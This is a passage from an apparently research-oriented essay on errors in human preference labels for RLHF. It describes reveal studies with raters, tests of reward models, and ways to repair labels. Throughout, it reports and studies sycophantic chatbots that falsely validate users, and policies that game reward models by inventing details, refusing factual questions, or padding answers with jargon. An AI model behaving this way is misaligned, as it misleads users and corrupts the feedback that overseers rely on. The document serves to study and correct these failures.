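The best argument for calling the liking a value is that people want comfort as well as advice, and someone who wants kindness from a chatbot and knows that they are getting it has made no mistake. The warnings did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for, so those benefits apparently don't depend on thinking the chatbot impartial. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that the comfort served a therapeutic function for users dealing with trauma, mental illness or long isolation.

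The best argument for calling it a mistake is that many users don't know this. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they liked it partly for its judgement, which was poor. The same researchers tested 11 models, now old, on 2,000 forum posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. Suppose a poster has an even chance of being in the right, and the models approve of everyone who is. Their approval would then raise that chance to only 1/(1 + 0.51), or 66%, so a user who treats it as a verdict is badly misinformed.

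Careful reasoning may not be enough to prevent this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational user. However, people don't seem to want as much flattery as possible. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated neutral or affirmative responses to personal and workplace conflicts higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain likewise found that their flattering versions were no more popular than the ordinary one.

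The evidence fits a mixture of mistakes and values better than either alone. Raters' trust in the flattering chatbot's judgment looks mostly like a mistake, because it rests on a false belief about how the chatbot reaches its verdicts, but their enjoyment of its sympathy can be a value.

A reveal could separate the two if it gave the rater a specific fact instead of a general warning. Naveed and Fain tested their models on 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. In 25% of pairs, the ordinary version told both sides they were not in the wrong, and the most flattering version did so in 63%. A researcher could run the same test on a rater's own comparison and report, "We gave this chatbot the other person's account of the quarrel, and it told them they were in the right too." If the rater still prefers the response after reading this and says it was comforting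 to hear, that is much stronger evidence that the preference expresses a value.

### Tests that separate the reasons

Five tests help sort the choices that raters keep. One of them, the belief question, is already in the script. The other four should come after the second choice so that they cannot influence it.

- **Belief.** A rater who doubts the information should also say why, because "I don't trust that website" calls for a different source, while "my own plant gets water every day" calls for an explanation.
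- **Restating the flaw.** The rater explains in their own words what is wrong with response A and what could happen to someone who followed it. Two people who don't know which response the rater kept should grade the answers.
- **Choosing for someone else.** The researcher asks, "A friend has just bought their first snake plant and will follow the advice exactly. Which response would you send?" The rater has no earlier choice to defend here.
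- **Rising severity.** The rater sees versions of response A with increasingly harmful errors.
- **Fresh informed raters.** The control group that learns the fact before choosing helps to show how many people keep A only because they chose it first.

The answers should roughly follow this pattern:

| Test | Cares more about something else | Does not believe it | Does not understand it | Is defending the choice |
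|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Accepts the fact | Rejects the fact | Either | Usually accepts it, or finds late reasons for doubt |
| Restating the flaw | Gives the error and its consequence | Describes it as the researcher's claim | Leaves out the error or its consequence | Gives the error but plays it down |
| For a friend | A, or B if the friend's needs differ | A | A | B |
| Rising severity | Switches at some point | Switches only for errors they recognise | Shows no clear pattern | Switches late |
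| Fresh informed raters | Choose A about as often | Choose A about as often | Choose A about as often | Choose A less often |

No single test is enough, because a defender may persuade themselves that the source is unreliable and then look like a sincere doubter. To check for this, the researcher can also ask fresh raters the belief question and compare their answers with those of everyone in the reveal group. Comparing them only with raters who kept A would bias the result, since people who disbelieve the fact are more likely to keep A.

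A further comparison takes little effort and often shows why the rater kept response A. The researcher corrects the watering advice in A, changes nothing else, and asks the rater to choose between the original and the corrected version. A rater who kept A for its tone should choose the corrected version, which has the same tone. A rater who prefers the original probably believes that daily watering is right.

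### Sorting one kept choice

Suppose a rater stays with response A after the reveal and explains, "It's friendly and covers everything a beginner needs." The answers and figures here are invented.

1. The rater calls the information "likely" to be correct, the fourth of five points, so disbelief is probably not the reason.
2. They write, "A says to water it every day, but the soil should dry out first or the roots will rot." They understand both the error and its consequence.
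3. They prefer the corrected version of A to the original, which confirms that they accept the fact and care about it to some extent.
4. They keep A when the error would only turn a few leaves yellow, but switch when it would kill the plant within a week. They are weighing the error against A's other qualities.
5. For the friend, they choose B.

The last answer is ambiguous. The rater may be defending A for themselves while giving a friend the better advice. Or they may think they would soon work out the watering, while a friend who follows the advice exactly would not.

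Comparison with fresh raters helps to estimate whether this rater's choice reflects values or attachment. Suppose 48% of the reveal group end up choosing A, compared with 40% of fresh informed raters. If attachment is the only difference between the groups, 40 of every 48 people in the reveal group who choose A would have chosen it without attachment. So the odds are 5 to 1 that this rater's choice is based on values, before we consider their answer about the friend.

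Now suppose that half of the fresh raters who choose A for themselves choose B for the friend, and that 90% of defenders would do so. If the rater chooses B for the friend, the odds that the original choice was value-based are multiplied by 0.5/0.9, lowering them to about 2.8 to 1, or a 74% chance. The researcher should record the choice as probably value-based and include the percentage.

If the rater had instead called the information "very unlikely" to be correct, the researcher would need to offer a better source and ask again. If the rater had written only that "A is a bit long", the researcher would need to explain the flaw more clearly before asking again. When a rater remains unconvinced or confused, the researcher should group that choice separately as unresolved, because they still don't know what the rater would prefer if they accepted the fact.

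Sorting all 120 kept choices also checks the estimate of 29 uncorrected mistakes. If 60 raters switch once they have a better source or a clearer explanation, the correction rate in the formula was probably too high, which made the estimate too low.

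## Using the result to correct labels and locate the fault

Suppose a chatbot recommends daily watering for snake plants more often after RLHF than before. The cause could be errors that raters missed, errors they accepted, or a policy that exploits the reward model. A reveal study can distinguish missed errors from accepted ones, but checking the reward model takes further tests.

### Finding the cause

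A developer can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Check that the fault grew during RLHF, by having experts count errors in answers to the same prompts from before and after. It may be older. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that two small models invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 83% and 95% of tests before reinforcement learning began.
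2. Test the reward model with best-of-N selection. Draw N responses to each prompt from the model as it was before RLHF, and keep the one with the highest score. If the fault becomes more common as N grows, the reward model favours it.
3. Run a reveal study on training comparisons in which one response has the fault.
4. Ask people to choose between answers from before and after RLHF. Tell half of them the relevant facts first.

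In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tried best-of-N selection on prompts that included a user's false belief. For roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, public reward models scored responses that agreed with the user higher, on average, than responses that corrected the user. As N grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

The estimated share of mistakes is a better guide to the source of the fault than the raw reversal rate, which has no cut-off between high and low. In the invented study, 64% of the conflicted labels were mistakes, so better-informed labels would probably remove much of the fault. If most raters keep the flawed response after understanding and believing the reveal, their labels reflect what they value. If few raters chose the flawed response before the reveal, the labels are sound and the reward model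 is the most likely source of the fault.

The choices in step 4 help to confirm the diagnosis:

| Higher reward-model score | Uninformed people prefer | Informed people prefer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| After RLHF | After RLHF | Before RLHF | People miss the fault |
| After RLHF | After RLHF | After RLHF | People accept the fault for the sake of something else |
| After RLHF | Before RLHF | Before RLHF | The policy exploits the reward model |

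The top row has a second explanation. RLHF can train a policy to write answers more persuasive than any in the original dataset, so people may miss errors in the new answers that they would have caught in the old ones. A reveal study would then find few rater mistakes on the old comparisons and many on the new answers.

Correct labels can still produce a faulty model. Wang and colleagues used two large reward models both as their standard of quality and to label the training data, so the labels were correct by definition. They then trained smaller reward models from three model families on these labels and used two of them for reinforcement learning. These two each agreed with 79.8% of the held-out test labels, yet they led to nearly opposite faults. Policies trained against one invented details in 97% to 100% of tests, while policies trained against the other left 67% to 98% of ordinary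 factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

To measure such exploitation, Wang and colleagues compare the gain in quality with the gain in reward-model score, both in standard deviations:

share of the gain that is not real = 1 − (gain in quality) / (gain in score).

By the end of training this share was 41% to 66%. In one run it was 7% after 50 steps and 39% after 600, so a test of an early version would have missed most of the problem. A developer can use informed people's ratings as the measure of quality. But the share will also be high when the labels are mistaken, because informed people will then disagree with what the reward model correctly learned from them. Step 4 includes uninformed people for this reason.

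Quality levelled off in those runs, but it can also collapse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's reward rose while its answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon. Its answers to 141 of the 320 test questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

### When several causes combine

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training comparisons. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or length, and asked three people to judge each pair. On the jargon pairs, reward models trained on the data disagreed with the majority of the three people more than half the time. Across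 all five features studied, having more of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with the reward models' choices.

The developer can measure how much the mistaken labels contributed by correcting them, training again and comparing the results. Suppose 10% of answers about plants were wrong before RLHF, 30% were wrong afterwards, and 18% are wrong after RLHF with corrected labels. The mistaken labels and their effects in training then account for 12 of the 20 added percentage points. To explain the other 8, the developer can show informed people the answers that are still wrong alongside sound ones. If they prefer the wrong answers, the cause is what people value. If only the reward model scores the wrong answers higher, the cause is exploitation of the reward model.

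Training runs vary by chance, so this comparison needs several runs of each kind. Best-of-N selection with the original and corrected reward models takes less compute and can serve as a first test.

### How much mistaken labels matter

Wu measured the damage from mistaken labels by randomly swapping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on it. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. The usual measure, how often the model picks the response that raters chose, changed little at first as more labels were swapped. The figures below are for the smaller model.

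| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test comparisons ranked differently than by the model trained on unswapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A ranking can still be correct when its margin shrinks. If a share s of labels is swapped at random, a preference probability p becomes ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½). When s is below one half, this moves every preference towards an even split without reversing it.

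The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40% of test comparisons differently, compared with only 23% when the swapped 30% had the largest margins. People also tend to waver on close comparisons, so errors may be most common where they do the most harm. A reveal study should therefore report results separately for close and clear comparisons.

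Wu also used the corrupted reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the model trained on unswapped labels scored the selected responses no higher than ones picked at random. But the corrupted model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased.

These results don't provide a safe limit for other datasets. Commercial reward models are usually much larger, Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noise before any were swapped. The amount of noise also varies between real datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.44% of the labels are noisy in one common dataset and 47.77% in another. Such estimates do not separate mistakes from unusual tastes.

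### Why shared mistakes can be worse than random ones

Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that many raters share do not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons are between a friendly wrong answer and a plain correct one, and informed raters would choose the correct answer in 80 of them. If 50 random labels in the whole dataset are wrong, about five fall among these 100, and the correct answer still wins about 77. If all 50 errors come from raters who missed the flaw in a friendly answer, the correct answer wins only 30. Both datasets have 50 wrong labels, but the reward model learns to favour the friendly wrong answers only in the second case.

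Even a slight shared error can grow during training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a shift that raises the probability of choosing one kind of response from 50% to 53%. In the standard reward model, this is a difference in reward of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training changes the odds of one kind of response over another as follows:

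odds after = odds before × e^(β × difference in reward).

Here β is the strength of optimisation. If β is 10 and the policy produced both kinds equally often before training, the favoured kind makes up 77% of its responses afterwards.

Some consistent errors are harmless, though. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models learned from ratings of how much better one response was than another. A consistent shift in how raters used the scale barely affected the models' accuracy. A rater who always writes "much better" where others write "better" still ranks the responses correctly. Randomising half the labels lowered accuracy to 75.7% on one benchmark and 62.9% on another, where chance would give 50%. Consistent errors are dangerous when they depend on something a policy can learn to produce, such as a friendly tone.

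### Repairing the labels

The most direct repair is to replace each reversed label with the rater's second choice. In the invented study, this would correct 164 mistakes, add 16 false switches and leave 29 mistakes uncorrected. But a dataset of 100,000 labels with the same error rate would contain about 19,300 mistakes, and replacing the audited labels would correct fewer than 1% of those mistakes. The reveal study is more useful for showing which kinds of comparison need attention.

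Developers can extend the correction with automatic methods, but flipping labels that way is risky. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method checked every label against six public reward models. Removing the labels that most of the models contradicted improved the trained model's average score on all four datasets, while flipping those labels improved it on one and lowered it on three. Many of these labels came from vague prompts with two poor responses, and some were correct. The scores came from another reward model, so they may miss errors that reward models share.

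Yeh and Li point out that without ground truth they could not count how many good labels each method removed. A reveal study can supply a small set of checked labels for that purpose. It also gives better grounds for flipping labels, because the raters themselves have changed their minds.

Another option is to give less weight to kinds of comparison with many reversals, but this doesn't change which response the reward model learns to prefer. If the correct answer wins only 30 of 100 comparisons, halving the weight of all 100 still teaches the model to prefer the wrong one. The developer could instead train on probabilities. If 93% of conflicted labels involving serious flaws are mistakes, as in the earlier example, the reward model would learn a 93% preference for the correct response. For minor flaws the figure would be 36%, so the model would still favour the response that raters chose.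 This method assumes that raters who made a mistake would otherwise have preferred the other response. It also requires the ground truth for every comparison, though not a second session with every rater.

Giving raters the facts before they judge prevents mistakes in new data, but it costs more per label, and raters may focus too much on whatever the researcher points out. An AI assistant can reduce the cost, but people often follow wrong advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant on sentences where the AI was less accurate than the raters. The assistant supplied search results and checked quotations, which could help a rater even when the AI's conclusion was wrong. Developers can also have raters label only responses to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having people label responses to their own prompts makes sycophancy worse,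 because a rater who shares the user's false belief will favour the response that agrees with it.

If the reward model is at fault, the fix has to change how it is trained or how the policy uses it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses, which reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward with their quality standard on randomly chosen responses and penalised inflated scores. Frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty. Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model also slows exploitation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

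### Training on feedback given after outcomes

Developers can also collect feedback once the consequences of advice are known. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping experiment tested the resulting chatbots on people, call their training method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). An AI model stands in for the human evaluator:

1. A simulated customer consults two versions of a shopping service and decides what to buy from each.
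2. An AI model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution. It does not see the conversation.
3. The simulated customer learns the outcome and says which service was better.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons, either through a reward model or directly on the preferences.

In ordinary RLHF, the customer gives feedback without learning the outcome. The table shows how this affects one small chatbot, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

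| Training | Customer's rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reward model, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct training, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The researchers trained the models only on shopping, but the effect carried over to general tests. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods, the hindsight model (RLHS) was more accurate than the RLHF model. On TrustLLM, a broader set of tests, average accuracy on tasks involving made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. Sycophancy, measured by how far answers shifted with a user's stated preferences, hardly changed. It was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after RLHF and 0.667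 after RLHS.

The benefit of 0.18 is a large improvement but far below the maximum of 1. The simulated customers had fixed requirements, so the method did not have to discover what people value. A simulation can also miss harm that occurs after it ends. Liang and colleagues show that after N simulated steps, the later steps can change the comparison by up to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of benefit in one step, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 3 times the range after 10 steps and 0.05 times the range after 50.

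Real users sometimes report outcomes without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up complaints such as "I said YES or NO only". It compares the model's original response with what the model would be likely to write if given the complaint beforehand, and trains the model towards the latter.

But people can be polite even when a system fails them. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small shopping model learned from simulated users, some of whom thanked it warmly and left without getting what they wanted. In three of five runs, the system counted one to three of these farewells as successes on the first night. In those runs, the model's scores on daily tests fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. A developer should check the outcome rather than infer it from the user's tone.

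### Correcting only what can be checked

Correcting labels only where the truth is available might teach a model to be accurate on those topics and persuasive elsewhere. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. If developers correct labels on plant care but not on relationship advice, the reward model can learn to reward accuracy on the first and confidence on the second. A policy that can tell the topics apart would then be rewarded for behaving differently on each.

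Economic theory offers some support. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that workers with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and colleagues also found an early sign of such adaptation. When a fixed threshold decided which responses got an extra check, slightly more responses than expected fell just below it.

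The RLHS results suggest that the split isn't inevitable, since training on checkable shopping advice made the model more truthful on unrelated questions. A developer could test this by correcting the labels on plant care and programming, leaving the medical labels alone, and having doctors check the medical answers. If the model made more medical errors than one trained on uncorrected labels, that would support the argument, while fewer errors would suggest that accuracy spreads from the corrected subjects to medicine.

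### Tasks that nobody can check

A measured mistake rate does not carry over directly to tasks where nobody can supply the truth. In the invented study, 19% of all labels were mistakes. On harder tasks, raters would probably choose the worse response more often. If 45% of labels conflicted with the truth instead of 30%, and the same share of those were mistakes, then 29% of all labels would be mistakes. But nobody could measure that 45% without the truth.

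Raters' preferences are more likely than their error rates to carry over from questions that can be checked to questions that can't. People who reject a friendly answer once they learn it gives a dangerous dose would probably also want to know about a similar error in an analysis too long for anyone to check. Frequent reversals on checkable medical questions are therefore a reason to distrust labels on uncheckable ones, though they don't show which labels are wrong.

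Researchers can look for a trend in the rate of mistaken labels by using tasks that raters find increasingly hard but experts can still check. Suppose 10% of labels are mistaken when an expert needs a minute to find the error, 20% when it takes an hour and 30% when it takes a day. The rate is then probably higher still for errors that no expert can find. It would be unwise to extrapolate a precise figure, because a model capable of work that experts can't check may also be better at making its errors convincing.

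Knowing where raters are unreliable can reduce the number of labels needed to correct for it. In the theoretical working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers feedback that leans slightly towards or away from the better response on some prompts and is pure chance on the rest. If the lean is 10 percentage points and affects 5% of prompts, finding its direction well enough to cut the expected loss to a tenth takes about 115 labels from the affected prompts. Someone who can recognise those prompts would have to look through about 2,300 to find 115, but would need labels only for the 115. Somebody would still have to know which response is truly better, because the test counts how often the labels favour it.

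Some tasks can't be checked when raters judge them but can be checked later. A forecast comes true or fails, and a later experiment may settle a scientific claim. If researchers store the responses along with raters' choices, reasons and confidence, they can show raters the truth once it is known.
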